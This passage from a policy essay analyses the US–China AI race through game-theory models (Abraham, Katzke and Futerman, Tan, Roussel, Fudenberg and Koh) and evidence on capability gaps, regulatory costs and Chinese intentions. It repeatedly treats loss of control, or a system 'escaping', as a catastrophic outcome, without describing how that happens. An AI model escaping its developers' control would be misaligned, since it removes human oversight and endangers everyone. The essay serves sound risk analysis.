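Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country will pay *c* whatever it does, so accelerating brings the same improvement in its chances for no additional cost, and it should always do so. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger than the left-hand side. (Abraham and colleagues call the second game a coordination game.)

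For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 25%. Accelerating against a slower rival is then worth 20. A 1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 makes *c* 10, which isn't enough to deter either country. A 3% chance makes *c* 30, and each country would rather stay at baseline as long as the other does.

In practice, countries choose repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game in rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. The temptation to accelerate is now the net gain from the single-round game multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives this round (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't), so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems closer. With the numbers above and a *c* of 10, the net gain is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, the temptation is about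 1.1, and a country will stay at baseline if doing so earns it at least that much more in the meantime. If the chance is 50%, the temptation is 10.

That condition is hard to meet, because a country that accelerates alone will often have better products to sell in the meantime. Threats make it easier. If each country vows to accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is far enough away, restraint can last provided both earn more from a steady pace than from a mutual race. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

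The model assumes that a second country that accelerates adds nothing to the danger. This pushes the result towards racing, because slowing down can never be the best response to a rival that is already racing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. Restraint in the model also means only a baseline pace of development, which is much weaker than a prohibition on superintelligence.

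### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that make a race attractive: superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well-informed and concerned above all with survival. It argues that, under these assumptions, a race threatens a state's survival in three ways. A rival may attack rather than let its opponent build superintelligence, the winner may lose control of the system, and whoever controls it may overthrow democracy at home.

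The paper argues that Premise 1 makes losing control more likely as well as more harmful. A system with a decisive advantage must beat other countries' AI as well as their armies. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires extremely rapid improvement, which leaves researchers little time to develop methods of control and may make their existing methods useless.

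Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and that each would build it only because it fears the other will. They illustrate this trust dilemma with payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Katzke and Futerman don't claim that states will cooperate automatically. In one of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad, so it builds. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who weighed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. But their argument doesn't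 require states to be so selfless, because the same self-interested America would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

The weak point is the claim that any "non-negligible" danger is enough to make both sides prefer restraint. This follows if states want only to be safe, because a safe state gains nothing by beating a rival that has stopped. But a government that also wants the benefits of winning will accept some danger to get them. President Trump's slogan about winning seems to express a goal beyond survival.

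### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much danger it takes to deter racing. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. A safe win is worth +10, a rival's safe win −10, and loss of control −100 for both. If both hold back, each gets 0. The probability of losing control is *q* if only one country races and *p* if both do. (This *q* is unrelated to the one in the inequality for premise 4.) If both race, each is equally likely to win.

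A country that races against a restrained rival gets +10 with probability 1 − *q* and −100 with probability *q*, for an average of 10 − 110*q*. A country that restrains itself while its rival races gets −10 − 90*q* on average. If both race, the +10 for winning safely and the −10 for losing safely cancel out on average, leaving each country with −100*p*.

| Chance of losing control | Race alone | Both restrained | Both race | Restrained, rival races | Result |
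|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 5%, *p* = 12% | 4.5 | 0 | −12 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 10%, *p* = 15% | −1 | 0 | −15 | −19 | Trust dilemma |
| *q* = 10%, *p* = 25% | −1 | 0 | −25 | −19 | Restraint is always best |

In the top row, a country prefers racing alone (4.5) to mutual restraint (0), and prefers a mutual race (−12) to being the only one that holds back (−14.5). Both countries therefore race and end up at −12, although mutual restraint would have given them 0. In the middle row, racing alone is no longer worth it, but a country that expects its rival to race should still race too, since −15 is better than −19. In the bottom row, racing is so dangerous that a country should hold back even if it knows its rival will race.

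Two limits separate these results. A country gains by racing against a restrained rival only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and against a racing rival only if *p* is below 10% plus nine-tenths of *q*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* and *p* are both below their limits, a trust dilemma when only *p* is, and a game of chicken when only *q* is. In chicken, each country wants to race alone and hopes to frighten the other into stopping.

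*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model and puts the first boundary in the same place. The critical probability is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the cost of losing control. The post replies to a commentator who thought that mutual deterrence needs a chance of doom "well north of 50%". Under this formula, the threshold reaches 50% only if winning is as good as losing control is bad. Raising the value of a safe win from 10 to 50 would raise the threshold to 33%, and a country would race against a restrained rival at any risk up to that level.

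### What fear of the rival changes

That formula does not include the harm a state would suffer if its rival won, because a rival that has stopped racing cannot win. So only the desire to win, and not fear of a Chinese victory alone, can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

A country's fear of a rival's win matters when the rival might race. In the bottom row of the table, where a rival's safe win is worth −10 to the country, restraint is best whatever the rival does. If that value falls to −30, a country that holds back while its rival races gets −37, while one that joins the race gets −32.5. The game is then a trust dilemma, in which each country should hold back if it expects the other to hold back and race if it expects the other to race. This happens once a rival's win is a little more than twice as bad as winning is good.

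Within a trust dilemma, fear raises the amount of trust each side needs. With *q* at 10% and *p* at 15%, a country should hold back only if it is sufficiently confident that its rival will do the same:

| Cost of a rival's safe win | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 30 | 93% |
| 100 (as bad as losing control) | 98% |

Katzke and Futerman's argument that verification could be far from perfect holds only in some cases. They reason that the wider the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race, the less certain each side has to be that the other will cooperate. With the payoffs in their illustration, a country should cooperate if it sees just over an 11% chance that the other will. This rule works when the gap widens because racing together has become more dangerous. Raising *p* from 15% to 17%, for example, cuts the confidence needed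 from 80% to 67%. The rule fails when the gap widens because the rivals fear each other more, since being betrayed then gets worse faster than the mutual race does. Two hostile governments could therefore both want a treaty but each need to be nearly certain that the other would comply before keeping it.

### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. The paper models the end of a race, when each country must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each country 1,000, and the loser of the race gets nothing. A country that deploys a system worth *V* has an expected payoff of 0.9*V* − 100 − 10. If its rival deploys an equally safe system first, its expected payoff is −100.

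The expected payoff from catastrophe, −100, is the same whether a state deploys first or comes second, so it cancels out. Deploying first is therefore better than coming second whenever *V* is above about 11, even though deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above about 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where rational countries rush to deploy something they expect to lose from. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000, the upper limit rises to 233 and the lower one stays at 11. A worse catastrophe therefore leaves the incentive to race unchanged and makes a self-defeating deployment more likely.

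A country has a stronger incentive to deploy first if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system is 90% safe and its rival's only 85%, deploying first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 in this example. This incentive grows as the country's fear of catastrophe grows. Anthropic uses the same kind of reasoning to justify staying at the frontier of AI development.

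The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. Tan defends this by saying that RAND's model describes the period before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but it assumes premise 2 without supporting it, and it again leaves out the possibility that both wait. The worked example gives Tan's result when *p* equals *q*, meaning that a second racer adds no danger. Racing is then always the best response to a rival that races, however terrible the outcome. If a second racer does add danger, the size of the catastrophe matters again. A second racer probably would add danger, because rivalry weakens precautions, as Armstrong and colleagues showed.

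Tan does identify ways to avoid the race. As the loser's share of the benefits approaches half, the value at which deploying first becomes worthwhile rises without limit. Making developers liable for the harm they cause can also prevent the race in his model, though nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

### When one side is ahead

The models so far mostly treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a capability gap. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The paper assumes that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. It sets the benefit of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from losing control against that.

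If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, the formulas give a forced race when the harm from losing control is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they give a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each side pauses whatever the other does. These figures assume that small differences in capability largely decide who wins. If the outcome is less predictable, racing gives less of an advantage, and the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

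Pausing is easier for a clear leader. If one country has an 88% chance of winning when both adopt the same policy, it should pause regardless of what its rival does once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.4, because it would still have a 62% chance of winning if its rival raced. The country behind will join the pause only above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Dodge and Hochberg fear that a treaty would lead to this situation, but in the model the leader is right to pause even though its rival cheats, because the added danger of racing would outweigh the benefit of extra speed.

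Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Part of their evidence is the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump has since revoked it, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

### Slowing down without stopping

A choice between racing and a complete halt leaves out most of the policies that people propose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can choose any speed from a pause to full speed, and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety research, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

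When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and companies instead follow a pattern called pacing. Companies that are level advance no faster than safety research once they have caught up with it, and a company that gets ahead eventually waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can persist. This resembles the three rows of the worked example, although these companies care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, but it never rules out a race.

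Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their results on safety research are less certain to apply, because its effects differ in other models. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### What each side can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities was dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes pacing harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in the older model choose only once. They can use what they know to decide how many safety precautions to skip, but can't respond to a rival's later moves. Governments can respond, so the newer result is probably the better guide to a long competition.

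*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies for which stopping is permanent, and shows that much depends on how quickly each detects that the other has stopped. If detection is immediate, neither continues past a definite point. If it is slow enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. Each company may also suspect that the other is the kind that never stops, and with too little trust they always continue until disaster. Better monitoring can backfire at first, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first. Being the first to stop becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

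*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players made more unsafe choices when they were behind or when their rivals had played unsafely. In the game, as described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the leader wins a prize of 100 after an unknown number of rounds. Unsafe moves make a company more likely to lose everything. Only the company that plays unsafely bears this risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared catastrophes. It does suggest that a country that believes it is losing may take more risks.

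### More players and disputed odds

A pact between the United States and China would be of limited use if a third country could build the same system. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but they haven't modelled this. Companies pose a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Governments could respond by encouraging mergers, but this would concentrate a powerful technology in fewer hands.

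Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies, but a company may want profit or prestige more than national security. Governments have divided aims too. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American ruling party also competes in elections every four years, and may favour policies that bring benefits before the next one. More complex models can also make cooperation look harder. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable, although risks that accumulate over time could still create conditions for cooperation.

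The probability of losing control is the hardest value to supply. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of human extinction, often around 5%, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Those forecasts don't measure *q*, the danger if one country races. But they show that informed people disagree across a range that includes 9.1%, where the worked example changes from one dilemma to the other.

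The two governments may disagree just as much. Suppose one believes the figures in the top row of the table, where *q* is 5% and *p* is 12%, and the other believes those in the bottom row, where they are 10% and 25%. The first will race and the second will hold back, whatever the other does, so the government that worries less about losing control builds the system.

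## How long a lead lasts, what safety rules cost and whether China is racing

The game-theory models depend on facts that theory cannot provide: how far ahead the United States is, how much safety rules would slow it down, and what China is trying to achieve. The evidence is fairly good on the first question and thinner on the other two, and people on both sides have overstated that thinner evidence.

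### Measuring the gap

Stanford University's annual AI Index relies on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The latest results are in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index and works out how many months Chinese models trail American ones.

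The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run its own tests of two Chinese companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

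| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Votes on the best US and Chinese models | US ahead by 2.7% |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Benchmark index, US and Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Tests in five fields, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Tests in four fields, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
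| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tests, open and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", but the small percentage gap on Arena means very little. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, where the difference in points predicts who wins. In March, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449, so on the usual formula voters should prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. The edge may be small because both models already answer most everyday questions well. Stanford HAI also warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

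CAISI's method shows larger differences on harder work. It treats models like pupils sitting an exam, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is then

1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

On the scale CAISI derives from this, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The two were almost level at competition mathematics, scoring 97% and 100% on one test. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

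CAISI, an American agency, estimates that DeepSeek's V4 is about eight months behind the American models, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests put the gap at about two months. CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps make it less likely that its estimate reflects a national bias. Private tests also have an advantage over public ones, whose questions can end up in a model's training data.

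The choice of measure mattered even more in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 other tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. These tests covered only hacking, so Kimi K3 may be closer to the frontier in other fields.

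Press reports from the autumn differ on whether China is catching up. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford HAI's figure for March was lower. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

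Most test-based measures put the recent gap at four to eight months. They compare models that developers have released or handed over for testing, so the gap between the laboratories' best internal systems could be wider or narrower.

### How a follower catches up

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind. Each American advance therefore brings only a short lead, but the United States has stayed ahead for about three years.

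Developers can stay close behind through distillation, in which they send a stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This gives them some of the benefit of the other company's research for the price of the questions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. That would make sense if American models refused most requests for attack software, leaving little to copy.

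A trained model is a set of numbers in computer files, so a thief who copies those files has the whole model. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, notes that an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI work in 2023. Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs, and confidentiality agreements can't fully prevent this. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

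Open release goes further and gives the model to everybody. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, other developers soon built a family of models from it. Now Chinese companies release some of the best open models on purpose. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper open models.

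Repeating an advance also costs much less than making it the first time. Abiri reports that a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Like export controls, better security against theft and blocks on accounts that harvest models' answers would lengthen the American lead without making AI less safe. Copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake. If American developers stopped for six months, Chinese developers could use that time to learn from everything already on the market. To go further, they would have to do original research with far less computing power. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure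 as China.

So a pause could use up most of the lead without putting China ahead. Whether that is acceptable depends on premise 1. Letting China draw level does little harm if the two countries are competing to sell chatbots, but it could do a great deal if whoever is ahead when AI begins to improve itself gains a decisive advantage.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of removing safety rules to win the AI race, and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that the policy makes sense only if the resulting lead will last, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning the race makes a country safer on balance.

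Abiri cites the 2025 AI Index against the first assumption. The American lead over China on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The gaps narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI that year and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri concludes that countries which drop their safety rules accept permanent risks in return for temporary benefits.

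The trend looks less dramatic now, since the Arena gap had widened again to 2.7% by March 2026. Scores on older tests also converge when the best models get almost everything right, so that convergence is little evidence of who is better at hard tasks. Abiri is right that nobody has kept a particular capability exclusive for long, but he goes too far if he means that the American lead is disappearing.

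A better reply to Abiri comes from the theory of an intelligence explosion. His figures come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work and progress becomes five times faster, a seven-month lag would represent about as much progress as three years does today. A lead that has little military value now might then have a great deal. Past measurements of the gap can't show whether this will happen.

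A delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead. Three months is a quarter of a one-year lead but more than two-fifths of a seven-month one. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the case for racing, because a short lead is less valuable, but also strengthens it, because a short lead is easier to lose.

### What the rules cost

The second assumption is that safety rules cause serious delay. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing because the people who hold it think the drag is high.

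Abiri's most relevant evidence comes from China. The country has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, although American critics of regulation often assume that its companies face none. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for roughly six months while they carried out the mandatory security assessment. Abiri says that most leading Chinese language models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their paperwork, and that 346 services had registered by March 2025.

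This shows that China has restricted its own AI developers, and that rules can cause delays as long as the entire current gap between the two countries, at least when they are new. The Chinese assessments mostly cover political content, so an American test for dangerous abilities would cause a different delay.

Much of Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI:

- The British financial regulator lets companies try out new products under supervision in what it calls a sandbox. This cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
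- IBM reports that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needed to clear outside data for use in AI by 58%.
- After Congress reformed American drug regulation in 1992 and again later, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9.
- The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. Abiri offers it as an example of badly designed regulation.

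These cases refute the claim that every rule slows an industry down, but they don't show that AI safety rules would be a small burden. Companies that complete a regulator's sandbox were probably already better than average, and IBM sells the kind of governance it praises. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI rules. In that survey, 57% named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but they were talking about growth in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

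The drug example may even help the other side. A review of 9.9 months is much shorter than one of 26.6 months, but it is still longer than the average American lead over China. If developers had to wait that long before using each new model, Chinese companies would have time to catch up.

How much a safety rule slows a developer depends on what it delays. If it delays only a model's release, the developer loses sales and customers but little research time, because it can start on the next model. A rule that applies before the company uses the model internally slows research more, because developers increasingly rely on their newest models to help build the next ones. But internal use is also where a developer would first lose control of an unreleased model, so the rule that does most to prevent loss of control is likely to be among those that slow research most.

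There are few good measurements of the burden safety testing places on frontier developers, but government evaluations give a rough idea of the time involved. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later. The first joint results on Kimi K3 took a week. If a test of either length held up an American model for its full duration, the delay would use between 3% and 10% of a seven-month lead.

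Those evaluations measured abilities and safeguards against misuse. A serious investigation of whether a model has dangerous aims could take longer, and a bad result would mean further delay while the developer fixed the problem. Three weeks of testing would still leave the United States ahead on almost any of the measures above, but a year's pause would not, unless China paused too or could not keep up without American models to copy.

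### Whether being first makes a country safer

The third assumption matters most to Abiri, and it has a respectable history. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski thought peace was more likely when one side was much stronger, because the stronger side would not need to fight and the weaker would be foolish to try. A lead of four to eight months may not give either side that kind of dominance, particularly if neither government can measure the lead with confidence.

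Abiri uses three periods from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He expects AI to help people carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation in the near term, and build biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he expects systems that people can't control. He argues that deregulation makes each danger worse, because it removes safeguards at home while rivals obtain the same capabilities a few months later.

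This argument doesn't fully cover misuse, because American rules don't bind Chinese developers, whose open models are already fairly permissive. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop a working exploit, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping either. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards. Supporters of faster development can reasonably argue that Americans will face attacks using these models whatever Congress does, and that they need the best models for defence.

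That answer doesn't work as well for loss of control. A rule that makes an American company check its own system reduces the chance that that system will escape, whatever China does. Abiri's case for regulation is therefore strongest for loss of control, the danger he places furthest in the future.

### Risk management as a way to compete

Abiri mostly tries to show that the downsides of rules are smaller than people think. In a July 2026 RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson argues that managing risk well can help a country win. Jackson borrows a list of five AI races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global market in AI systems, to apply AI to military and intelligence work, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country can win the race to develop AGI and do badly in the others.

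In this picture, developing AGI first is the sprint. A marathon follows, in which countries benefit from using the technology and suffer the damage it does. Jackson expects plenty of damage, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct mistakes. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

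The winner of the marathon is whoever accumulates the largest net benefit, meaning benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson gives the example of a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the leader's. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader's costs are 90 a year, for a net gain of 10. The runner-up starts two years later, but its costs are 85.5 a year, for a net gain of 14.5. Its accumulated total passes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started.

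If the leader's costs are 103 instead, it wins the race but loses 3 a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 97.85, gains a little over 2.

The result depends heavily on how much damage AI does. If the leader suffers only 10 points of damage a year, the same 5% advantage is worth half a point, and the runner-up needs about 362 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that risk management matters less when damage is mild. His argument is strong if AI accidents cancel most of the gains from AI, and it weakens as the damage shrinks.

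It also assumes that the competition will be long. If premise 1 is right and an early winner can dominate everyone else, the runner-up never gets to benefit from its better habits. And resilience at home only partly protects a country when accidents spread across borders, as Jackson expects in his worse scenarios.

Jackson writes mainly about how countries use AI after developers have built it: containing incidents, preparing infrastructure and recovering quickly. These measures need not slow frontier research, so premise 3 barely applies to them, but they do little to stop a developer from losing control of a superintelligence. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. Governments that wanted to compete without giving up speed could start with these measures.

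### What China is trying to do

Premise 2, that the rival will not stop, is partly a claim about what China wants.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known sceptic of the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. His evidence includes Chinese regulation and the resulting delay to ERNIE-Bot. He calls the 2023 rules heavy-handed and notes that analysts in China feared they would slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

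*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and the journalist Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies' role as power brokers in the supposed race. Both works help explain why Americans believe in the race, but Chinese behaviour is better evidence of whether they are right.

Some of that behaviour doesn't look like a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that there is none of the secrecy and technology control of the nuclear arms race. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models. According to Jackson, China's 2025 AI+ policy sets goals for using AI very widely across the economy, which is a different aim from building the most powerful system first.

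There is also plenty of evidence of China's ambition. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology, urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri, who collects these statements, also quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the *People's Daily*. Chinese regulators relaxed their draft rules in 2023, dropping a general licensing requirement but keeping security assessments and content controls. Abiri sees this as a milder Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice.

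Some Chinese companies have stated more ambitious AI goals than their government has. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the company was aiming for superintelligence. Such statements attract staff and investors, as they do in California, so they are weak evidence of what the companies will do. They are even weaker evidence of the state's intentions, though the state could adopt the same goals later.

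Bill Drexel makes the opposing case in *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Drexel, now at the Hudson Institute, says the competition is "unavoidably already underway" and that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can. In warfare, state power, genetic engineering and catastrophic risks, he sees a need for the United States and China to cooperate and little prospect that they will.

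Drexel takes loss of control seriously and compares it to NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and hit Russia itself. But he thinks the greatest source of catastrophic risk is China's poor safety culture, despite the country's regulations. He therefore thinks that spreading American AI around the world may be safer than pursuing limited diplomatic agreements. He adds that American warnings about extinction put off developing countries, which see the warnings as an excuse to hold them back, and that Beijing exploits this.

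Drexel's most interesting claim is that near-equality is itself dangerous, because if the rivals are level and one won't cooperate, both will lower their standards. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar in their model. When everyone knew who was ahead, a longer lead made the leader more careful. An American sprint might lengthen the lead, or it might persuade China to treat superintelligence as a national priority, which Drexel's evidence doesn't show that it does today. His examples of surveillance, military AI and genetic research show that China wants power and influence, but not whether it would refuse a limit on one very dangerous kind of system.

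China's intentions may affect its AI capabilities less than either side supposes. If China follows seven months behind the United States, partly by copying, it could reach superintelligence soon after the United States does, without ever having made it a goal. Its intentions matter much more if the United States proposes to stop. A government set on building superintelligence would continue alone, but one that mainly wants to keep up and to use AI in its factories and ministries would have less reason to.

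Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be sure which description fits. Abiri notes that policy debates in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States has misjudged a rival's arms programme before. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred long-range bombers, but reconnaissance flights found far fewer. After the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the fear shifted to missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Earlier forecasts had run into the hundreds,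 and the United States was in fact ahead in missiles.

By then Kennedy had sped up two American missile programmes. The Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles later in the decade. It might have done so anyway, but the sequence fits Jervis's security dilemma.

As with AI, thin evidence about a secretive rival let people believe what suited them. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the US Air Force had budgets to defend. But the two cases differ on capabilities. Americans in 1960 thought they were behind when they were ahead. Today most American officials say they are ahead by a modest margin, and anyone can download the leading Chinese open models and check. If Americans are overestimating something now, it is what China is aiming for.

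That kind of mistake is harder to correct. Satellites could count missile launchers in 1961 and can find large data centres today, but they can't reveal a government's intentions or how good an unreleased model is. Premise 2 could therefore stay in dispute for much longer than the missile gap did, with each side interpreting the same facts differently.

### Selling chips to a rival

American conduct is easier to observe. Advanced chips are one of the few parts of AI development that a government can withhold from another country, and Washington has alternately tightened and loosened its controls on them. New restrictions in 2025 cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Washington later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Rendall and colleagues read as a sign that it is not consistently racing.

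The H200 is a powerful chip. CAISI ran both DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on H200s and newer Nvidia chips to measure how capable the models were.

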